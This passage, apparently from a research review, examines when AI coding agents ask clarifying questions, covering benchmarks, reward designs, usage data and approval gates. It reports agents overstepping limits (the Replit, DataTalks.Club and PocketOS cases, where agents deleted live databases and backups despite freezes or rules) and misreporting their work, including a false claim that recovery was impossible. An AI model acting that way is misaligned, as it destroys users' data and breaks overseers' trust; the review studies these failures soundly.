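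Allaham and colleagues found the largest losses in the guarantees about the program's output. With up to ten questions, Sonnet 4.6 did no better overall on the assumptions about input and got many more of the guarantees wrong. A longer description can contain useful detail but also give the model more to mistranslate.

A team can't take a fixed question limit from either result. The projects in ICAE-Bench had more than 20 gaps each on average, so eight questions were too few, while the small Lean problems left less to ask about. In SWE-Clar, agents could ask as many questions as they liked and generally stopped too early. Weighing each question's likely value against the burden of asking it is a better guide than a count. For the price clean-up, one question about who still has a right to the old prices could be more useful than 20 about file names and formats.

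### How simulated users differ from colleagues

An agent's score can depend on which model simulates the user. Peng and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 as the coding agent with three simulated users, each run by a different model but given the same prepared answers and instructions. GLM-5.1's score ranged from 27.4% to 40.7%, and was lowest with the simulated user that helped it recover the most requirements. In SWE-Interact, Opus 4.8 passed 22.7% of tasks with one model as the user and 30.7% with another. A difference of a few points between agents is therefore weak evidence of which would work better with a particular team.

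*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) ranked five models using replays of recorded sessions and found that the best one also depended on how users specified and developed what they wanted. In addition, 16 people compared agents on replays of their own past sessions, which led 14 to change their rankings. A team with enough saved sessions could learn more from such a test than from a public ranking.

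*SWE-Journey* (2026) uses four types of user drawn from real interactions, because earlier benchmarks lacked user types specific to coding. This adds variety in writing style, but Raghavendra and colleagues cite several studies warning that simulated users also tend to be too cooperative, which can inflate agents' success.

A simulated client also answers immediately every time, while a busy colleague may take a day to reply or answer only the easiest of three questions. The agent then has to choose between waiting, doing other work and guessing. SWE-Clar's cost figures include the coding model's usage but not the client's time, so asking looks cheaper than it would be in a company.

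People can also be wrong or disagree with each other. In ClarEval, the scripted user sometimes gives partial answers or introduces new ambiguities, as people do in ordinary conversation. But each of these experiments has only one user, and the researchers score the agent against one fixed set of requirements, so an agent can score well by believing whatever the user says. If a developer says confidently that all the old contracts have expired, the agent should still check the accounts before deleting those contracts' prices.

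Allaham and colleagues propose testing agents with a simulated developer who leaves things out, is unsure or gives inconsistent answers. For the price table, the developer would say "I think those customers have all moved", the sales manager would say that one large customer had not, and the contracts team would reply the next day. The researchers would then check what each customer paid and whether the agent had waited for the contracts team's reply.

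## Training and designing agents to ask

Many agents have a tool for asking questions but still guess, possibly because their training gives them little reward for asking. Researchers have tried rewarding good questions and adding a second agent that looks for missing information. Companies have built planning modes and question tools into their products.

### Why training may discourage questions

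Suppose a company trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning, with nobody to answer the agent's questions. The reward is 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent guesses a missing requirement with a 10% chance of being right, it earns 0.1 on average. If it stops to ask, it never produces working code and earns 0. Training would therefore reinforce guessing, even when most guesses are wrong.

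This reward also treats every failure alike. In the rule that asking is worthwhile when p × L > c, the loss L would be the same for a badly worded message as for a wrong invoice, so the reward would not teach the agent which mistakes are more serious.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, the agent has four actions: run a command, think, view or edit a file, and finish, which ends the task. It has no action for asking a person a question. Elfeki and colleagues argue that SWE-bench and its successors both encourage silent guessing and fail to detect it. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, describe current agents as "largely optimized for autonomous execution".

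None of this shows that training caused the habit. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same underspecified tasks, one with someone to answer its questions and one without, and then compare how often each asks.

There is better evidence that training can make models ask more, as it did for the small model in HiL-Bench. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) trained a model on examples of clarification and more than doubled its rate of good questions, to 51.93%. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded agents for the quality of their clarification rather than for task success, and they still completed more tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

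### Rewarding questions that affect the result

A reward for asking questions has to distinguish useful questions from the rest. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) bases its reward on measurements of which missing information affects success.

They began with 112 SWE-bench issues that experts had rated as highly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the problem, external references and software versions. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 issues three times each, leaving out different categories. On a sample of 700 rewrites, a coding agent that couldn't ask questions solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete issues.

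To estimate how much each category mattered, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the categories present, then calculated Shapley values. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that category is added, across every possible order of adding the categories. With only two categories, if error information raised the predicted chance of success by 20 percentage points when added first and 10 when added second, its value would be 15 percentage points.

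Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behaviour scored 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so the researchers treat the order as a trend.

They also argue that the information people most often omit is not what matters most, but their figures conflict. In their text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the issues and error information from 33%, but in their table the two percentages are swapped. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most valuable.

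The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that are not generic or near-copies of other questions.
- **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the complete issue.
- **Relevance:** the average weight of the categories asked about, taken from the Shapley values.

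A set of questions that does too badly on one score gets no reward. The researchers did not use task success as the reward because each set would have needed a full run by the coding agent, and the result would not have shown which question helped.

They used this reward to train Clariti, a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 250 incomplete issues. Clariti asked its questions first, a simulated user answered, and a separate agent wrote the code:

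| Model that asked | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Clariti trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Clariti trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the complete issue | 41.6% | – |

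Clariti did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to only three tasks. Both the answerability and the relevance score seem to have helped, although even Clariti's questions had answers in the complete issue only 37% of the time. A real user may know more than the issue contains, or less.

The weights suit bug reports better than business rules, because they measure which facts help code pass tests. Error information has a weight of 0.340 and expected behaviour has 0.105. A question about what customers on old contracts should pay would probably count as expected behaviour, so it would get a lower weight than a request for an error message. A company could choose weights based on the harm a wrong guess would do, but this experiment did not test that. Clariti also asks before anyone has explored the code, so its questions wouldn't reflect the fact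 that some accounts still use the old prices.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster changed the design of the agent instead of its training. Their main agent explores the repository and edits the code, while a second agent reads the record of that work and decides whether information is missing. If so, the system asks a simulated user. For comparison, they told a single agent to check for missing information itself at every turn.

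They tested both designs on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness:

| Condition | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Incomplete issue, no questions | 54.8% |
| One agent that decides whether to ask | 61.2% |
| Two agents | 69.4% |
| One agent that must ask before starting | 70.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.8% |

In *Ask or Assume?*, the two-agent design closed about 91% of the performance gap between incomplete and complete issues, compared with 40% for a single agent that decided for itself whether to ask. But a single agent did just as well as the two-agent design when it was told the issue was incomplete and required to ask. Compared with requiring questions, adding the second agent therefore interrupts people less often but doesn't lead to better code.

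Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives further figures from the June revision of the study. (It gives the result with complete issues as 70.4%, but Edwards and Schuster give 70.8%.) The two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, averaging 3.06 questions on each of them. Without questions, Sonnet solved about 78% of the tasks on which this system did not ask. By subtraction, it solved about 44% of the others, and asking raised that to 66%. The system was therefore fairly good at choosing the tasks where it needed help.

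However, all these tasks were missing information, so the figures do not show how often the system would interrupt someone when nothing was missing. The choice of model also affects how much the system asks. With Kimi K2.6, the same design also reached 69.4% but asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 questions.

The timing of the two-agent system's questions is promising for the price table example. With Sonnet, the system asked 43.4% of its questions in the middle of the work, when an agent would find the accounts that still use old prices. The agent that had to ask put 97.6% of its questions near the start.

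*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested the two-agent idea with four other models and found a much smaller benefit. The test used 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. On average, adding the second agent raised the share of necessary questions that were asked from 19.3% to 23.6%, but lowered the share of asked questions that were useful from 41.6% to 33.0%. With the second agent, code passed slightly more often for GPT-5.5 (63.7% against 62.5%) and slightly less often for Gemini 3.1 Pro (55.5% against 56.1%).

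Fang and colleagues were comparing the design with their own, so the retest is not entirely neutral, and it used a different kind of task. Still, its result is a reason not to expect a second agent to close nine tenths of the gap everywhere.

CONTRA, their alternative, tests whether the answer to a question would change the program. It writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups consistently produce different outputs. For the price table, the answers might be "these customers keep their old prices" and "everyone moves to the new prices". The invoices would differ, so CONTRA would keep the question. It would drop a question about a variable name.

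CONTRA asked 38.0% of the necessary questions, and 45.4% of its questions were useful. Yet with GPT-5.5 the pass rate was only 64.6%, about two percentage points higher than when the model chose on its own whether to ask. The model probably guessed many of the missing details correctly, which is possible with common conventions but not with a private promise. CONTRA also has to generate the question first, and a difference in output does not show how much harm a wrong answer would cause.

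### Planning modes and question tools

Current products mostly rely on one agent and encourage it to ask before it edits anything. Claude can call the AskUserQuestion tool at any point, and Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* says the company prompts it to do so especially in plan mode. The tool shows the user options and pauses the agent until the user answers.

The options make a question quick to answer, but the model writes them. If Claude treats the old price table as left over from a migration, it may offer "archive it" and "delete it". A developer could choose either one without thinking about contracts.

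A company can also remove the AskUserQuestion tool by accident when it builds its own agent with Anthropic's development kit. If the company specifies a list of tools, AskUserQuestion won't work unless it's on the list, so Anthropic instructs companies to include it.

Codex also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the relevant files, identifies what it doesn't know and asks before changing any code, according to Daniel Vaughan's *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026). Google's *docs(plan): add ask_user tool documentation* describes the reverse order for Gemini CLI, where the agent first clarifies the goals with a question tool and then explores the code without changing it. Many gaps appear only during exploration, as in HiL-Bench, so an agent that follows this order needs to ask again afterwards.

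Anthropic says that Claude "seemed to like calling this tool" and that the results worked well. Fang and colleagues got less encouraging results in independent tests of Claude Code and OpenHands, both running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code asked only 6.3% of the necessary questions and OpenHands 8.4%. On complete tasks, where no questions were needed, Claude Code asked at least one 5% of the time and OpenHands 32.5%.

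A Claude model might improve these results, although Vaughan reports that Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.29 rounds of questions per task on the same benchmark. Neither figure isolates the effect of plan mode. The best support for planning first is still SWE-Clar, where two models did better when they asked all their questions before coding.

A harness's default instructions can discourage questions, as Trinh and colleagues found, but they can also encourage them. *CodeScout* (2026) reproduces the OpenHands instructions, which tell the agent to consult the user before spending time installing software if the project isn't ready to run tests. The agent can easily recognise when this instruction applies.

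Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews the agent's guesses after the work is finished. The plugin compares the request with the changes and lists the choices that the request left open. On 40 small tasks, it found 262 decisions. The agent's own account of its work left out 116 of them. Because the review comes after the work, it suits only changes that the developer can still reverse.

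### Whether a written rule is enough

A team could add "Ask before changing prices" to its documentation file. Unlike relying on the agent's judgment, this rule works even when the agent is not uncertain. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates an agent's confidence in an action from its uncertainty about the request, and an agent cleaning up the price table might have no doubts about either.

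Existing experiments support parts of this approach. Zhu and colleagues found that agents nearly always followed a written rule about a single design choice, although McMillan found that Claude complied much less with a rule it had to apply repeatedly. In HiL-Dynamics, strong instructions to ask also made Codex ask far more questions.

But those instructions covered missing information in general, and every task had gaps. *LHAW* (2026), another test of incomplete tasks, told agents that the task might be missing critical information. The rule about prices is different because it is one line among many, and the request may not mention changing prices. The agent has to recognise that deleting a table will change what some customers pay, and none of these experiments tests whether it can.

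Vaughan suggests more general rules for AGENTS.md, such as having the agent ask whenever a task lacks success criteria or uses an undefined business term. He reports no tests of these rules, and they could make the agent ask a lot of questions on ordinary work.

A more specific rule would be easier to apply:

"Before changing or deleting a price table, or any code that reads one, stop and ask which contracts it affects. The contracts team must confirm the answer. If nobody can confirm it, leave the prices unchanged."

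This names things the agent will see in the code, identifies who has the answer and covers the case where nobody replies. It takes almost no effort to add and should make the agent more likely to ask. The evidence does not justify relying on it alone to protect live customer prices.

### The cost of more questions

Asking takes up people's time even when it improves the code. In *Ask or Assume?*, the two-agent system with Sonnet asked about 211 questions per 100 tasks and solved 14.6 more of them than an agent that couldn't ask, or roughly 14 questions per extra task solved. In *Asking What Matters*, Clariti asked about 21 questions per extra task solved and GPT-5 asked about 39. If each answer took two minutes, someone would spend between about half an hour and an hour and a quarter answering questions for each extra task solved.

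A question can delay the work for much longer than it interrupts the developer. Claude Code's question tool pauses the agent, so a question asked at six in the evening may hold up the work until morning. Grouping questions at the planning stage reduces these delays and suits some developers. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, and two preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

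Looking for good questions also takes computation. CONTRA generates six programs for each question it tests. A reduced version made 66% to 96% fewer checks. The overall quality of the questions changed little for three of the four models but dropped sharply for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one demonstration of the plugin, coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47. The review raised the total to $0.70, and its report appeared about 130 seconds after the request.

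The plugin's 262 decisions average more than six per small task, and a developer may skim a list that long. The experiments with simulated users can't measure this, because a simulated user reads the twentieth question as carefully as the first. If people start choosing options without reading them, asking more often could make an agent look safer without preventing mistakes.

Some of this questioning is avoidable. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, a benchmark of 600 coding sessions, tests whether assistants can use a user's earlier sessions to avoid asking the same thing again. A team can already prevent some repeat questions by having the agent add each confirmed business rule to the shared documentation file, so that the contracts team has to explain the old prices only once.

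## What records of everyday use show

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which facts to leave out. Records of real sessions show how often agents ask for clarification in ordinary work and how often people have to correct them, but not how many necessary questions the agents failed to ask, because nobody identified the missing facts in advance.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest sample on this question. It covers interactive use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified 500,000 sessions by how complex the user's goal was, and Anthropic then compared how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification and how often people interrupted it. The unit is a turn, which runs from a user's message until Claude stops working.

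Claude's questions and people's interruptions both became more common as tasks became more complex, and Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex goals, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026). Cosmic AI, which sells content-management software, probably took the percentages from Anthropic's chart, since the text of Anthropic's post does not state them.

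Two reports give different baselines for the finding that Claude asked questions "more than twice as often". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* compares Claude's questions on the most complex tasks with its questions on the simplest ones. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reposts a summary that compares Claude's questions with people's interruptions. Anthropic appears to make both comparisons, one in the body of its post and the other in its summary, and both can be true. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns, 2.3 times the 7.1% in which people interrupted. If 16.4% is also more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks, Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on those.

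### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude analyse 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
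| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a request, the category closest to asking for a missing business fact. Offering the user a choice between approaches can also bring out such a fact, but only if one of the options involves it.

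Some questions from coding agents are mainly about whether to continue, and asking them does not necessarily mean the agent has noticed that it lacks information. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a small case study of optimising code for speed, Claude Code asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop.

In almost a third of interruptions, users gave Claude missing technical context or corrections. If that share also held for the most complex goals, users would interrupt for this reason in about 2.3% of turns on those goals. But Anthropic's category combines missing context with mistakes, doesn't separate business facts from technical ones, and doesn't show whether the user had already explained the same thing in an earlier session. It also leaves out problems that users noticed only after Claude finished, because they would then send a new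 message instead of interrupting.

People with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted in about 9%, although they approved fewer actions individually. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. Monitoring can catch a wrong assumption only if the person watching knows the right answer. The developer who requested the price clean-up would have no reason to interrupt.

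### Why a high question rate does not show reliability

Suppose two agents each work for 1,000 turns, 100 of which contain a critical decision point, and each asks a question in 160 turns. If one asks at 90 of the critical points and the other at 10, their question rates are identical, but the first misses 10 critical points and the second misses 90.

Researchers can use HiL-Bench to test whether an agent asks when it should because they know what information is missing from each task. Usage records show what an agent asked, but not when it should have asked or how much harm each missed question caused. In a separate sample of agent actions on Anthropic's public API, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. An agent could therefore ask often during routine work and still guess on the few actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

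Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect its behaviour. The company has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. It chose the measures and used its own model for the classification. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the users' conversations.

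In a later pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude still classified the conversations, and the researchers saw only the totals. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Only METR's study analyses Claude Code, and it examines the time saved rather than whether Claude asks for clarification when it should.

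### An independent count

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower question rate. The Stanford researchers collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool and agreed to share the results. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The recorded sessions used in SWE-Together came from this dataset.

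In the Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users interrupted Claude more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Anthropic reported the opposite, that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

The work's difficulty may explain part of the gap, since the 16.4% applies only to the most complex goals. The two studies may also have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a clarification stop with a call to Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool. Their full dataset contains 8,601 such calls and about 229,000 user prompts, or 3.8 calls per 100 prompts, which is close to the rate they report. If they counted only these calls, they missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text, which Anthropic's classification could have included.

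How often agents ask also depends on the type of work. Agents in SWE-chat asked in 6.8% of turns when writing code and in 2.7% when explaining or testing it. A team therefore can't assume that its own agents will ask at either study's headline rate.

Corrections were far more common than questions. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of prompts. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the messages, and it agreed with human experts on whether a message was this kind of pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. The figure also includes cases where users changed their minds, as well as bugs that no question would have prevented.

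Users often interrupted the agent just as it finished a plan. The tool call that ends planning made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This suggests that a written plan helps people who know the right answer catch wrong assumptions before the agent changes any code.

The sample also contains no private company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the logging tool's own repository. Sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work may be missing, which probably makes the agents look more successful than they were.

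### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what went wrong in 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 public repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the two studies partly overlap.

GPT-5.4 looked for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, then checked each one against the conversation. This left 16,118 episodes, and human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. An episode could have more than one label:

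| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misunderstood the code or system | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |

In 44.1% of the cases where the agent misread what the developer wanted, the request left out something important. For example, a developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. Such cases make up about 12% of all episodes. Developers objected about three times as often when an agent broke a rule they had stated.

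Unstated rules may still matter as much. A developer quickly notices when an agent ignores an instruction from five minutes ago, but may not learn about a broken contract until a customer complains. Tang and colleagues could count only mistakes that drew a visible objection in the chat, so they would miss a price clean-up that everyone wrongly thought had gone well.

Broken instructions made up 49.5% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32.3% in code editors. Their overall share grew over time, while the total rate of problems fell.

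Some developers told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, but it kept asking. The researchers counted these cases together with other cases where the agent didn't follow instructions, so their figures don't show how often developers found questions unnecessary.

In 90.5% of episodes, the harm was lost time or trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. This figure is less certain than the others, because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution in the log, and in 91.5% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

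### Losing and restoring context

Tang and colleagues also found that problems persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same repository. This could be because corrections did not carry over, or because both sessions involved the same developer, agent and difficult code. The finding therefore doesn't show how much of the repetition better memory would prevent.

Developers sometimes discard an agent's context on purpose. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot. Developers started new chats to refresh the context while continuing the same task. They also supplied background information themselves and had the assistant write plans to files.

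This works when the same person runs both sessions and can repeat a rule the agent has lost, but not when a colleague who never heard the rule runs the second one. In this sample the same person probably ran both sessions in most cases, since 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, found 96 that describe sessions losing direction, including cases where models lose earlier context. Of these, 54 were empirical studies. This is good evidence that the problem is real, but according to the review, the number of sources doesn't show how often the problem happens within a session.

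Session logs also miss developers who quietly rewrite the code, or who have stopped complaining after explaining the same rule many times. Researchers could find these cases by asking developers separate questions about repeating context, correcting wrong assumptions and answering questions they considered unnecessary.

### Who decides, and what the user knows

Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

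This division does not ensure that people make the important business decisions. In the price table example, the developer makes the planning decision to remove the table. While writing the clean-up script, Claude then decides what happens to the remaining accounts. That decision determines what customers pay, even though it can look like a detail of execution.

Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to check, and who corrected whom. A user could count as an expert without knowing how to code. One of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Such a user supplies the business context, so the agent doesn't have to remember or ask for it.

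Novices' sessions achieved what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate ranged from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while the other groups abandoned 5% to 7%.

Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. This makes it less likely that experts did better only because they chose easier tasks. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user who gave clear instructions and feedback might have scored higher on both. The link between expertise and success is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

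Verified success requires a favourable judgment from Claude and at least one piece of concrete evidence in the session, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. The faulty price clean-up could meet that standard, because the tests pass and the developer is satisfied. Anthropic did not measure what happened after the sessions ended, which is when the wrong invoices would go out.

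## Irreversible actions and approval gates

A developer can undo most of a coding agent's mistakes, because version control keeps earlier copies of the code. Four kinds of action are different:

- **Deleting data.** A deleted table comes back only if someone kept a copy elsewhere, and anything that changed since that copy is lost.
- **Changing a production system**, the live system that customers use. A team can put the old code back in minutes, but the invoices that the new code sent are already with the customers.
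- **Spending money.** A refund depends on the seller.
- **Publishing code.** Other people may copy it before the team withdraws it, so any password in it is no longer secret.

Work on the developer's own machine can also be at risk, because version control protects only what someone has saved to it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), requests that sound harmless, such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch", can involve commands that destroy data. The request to clean up the old price table sounds just as harmless.

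### Replit, July 2025

An agent from the online coding service Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, while he was using it to build an app. The deletion happened during a supposed freeze on changes. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted that mention another instruction, to show all proposed changes before making them.

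Nobody has established what the agent assumed. It wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text and may not give the real cause. The agent should have asked "May I run this command on the live database?", as Lemkin's instructions already required. The freeze existed only as an instruction, which an agent can receive and still not follow. Removing the agent's permission to change the live database would have enforced the freeze.

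The agent also claimed that recovery was impossible, but Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature for database changes, although the documentation refers to the development environment. After a loss like this, a developer should ask the provider what it can restore instead of relying on the agent's answer.

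### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The best-documented case comes from Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website on the same cloud infrastructure as the DataTalks.Club course platform. He managed that infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which records what it has already created. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one. The deletion followed in five steps:

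1. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating it again. Grigorev noticed and stopped it.
2. He told Claude to identify the new duplicates and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison.
4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
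5. Claude announced that it would remove the duplicates with Terraform's destroy command, since Terraform had created them. The command deleted the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

Claude had the right instruction but acted as if the state file listed only duplicates. It could have asked, "This file includes the course database. Should I delete that too?" It could also have found the mistake without asking, by comparing the list with what it had just created.

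Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. As with Claude's automatic memory, the problem was that the record of what was live existed on only one machine. Grigorev had also rejected Claude's advice to keep the two projects' infrastructure separate, which would have cost perhaps $5 to $10 more a month. He says the incident was his fault.

The command ran with automatic approval, the database had too little protection against deletion, and its automatic backups disappeared with it. Amazon Web Services found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion.

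### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held production data, instead of asking a person. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the agent used an access token that the company had not realised would allow the deletion.

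The Verge also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. This applies especially to what the agent had been told and what it assumed. Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a written explanation in which the agent admitted guessing and breaking explicit rules against destructive actions. It presumably guessed that only staging used the volume. Asking whether anything outside staging used it would have tested that guess.

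The token should have permitted only the operations the company needed, and Railway could have required confirmation before deleting a volume. The backups should have been stored where the same request couldn't delete them. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later restored the data and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

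These three cases show that such failures happen, but not how often they happen. They became public because the people affected wrote about them, and nobody counted the sessions in which agents had similar access and did no damage. The cases do suggest that clearer instructions alone would not have been enough, since Lemkin had forbidden changes without permission and Grigorev had told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

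### Tests of destructive actions

OpenAI began reporting a test of destructive actions with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It had observed that Codex models were more likely to try to destroy data when they came across edits a user had made during the work. So during training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also added instructions to Codex's command-line harness for the model to ask the user about such conflicts before continuing.

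OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares three models on this test and on a harder one, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without damaging the user's work. Higher scores are better, up to a maximum of 1:

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Preserved the user's work after a long session | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
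| Reverted its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on the first test and the worst on the other two measures. A good score for avoiding destructive actions therefore doesn't show that an agent can safely clean up after a long session. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the long sessions, so these scores don't estimate how often agents lose work in ordinary use.

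The newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* uses a different test, so its figures can't extend this table. OpenAI placed agents in realistic workplace applications, such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a written rule that tells the model when to get the user's approval. These are some of the results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where lower is better:

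| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

(The rate for transactions can exceed the overall rate only if OpenAI calculated it over a subset of the tasks.)

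The policy made a large difference for the older model, especially when money was involved. Astra needed it less, but still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases with the policy in place. Its 0.0% rate of destructive actions is encouraging, but the tests used office applications rather than live customer databases. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

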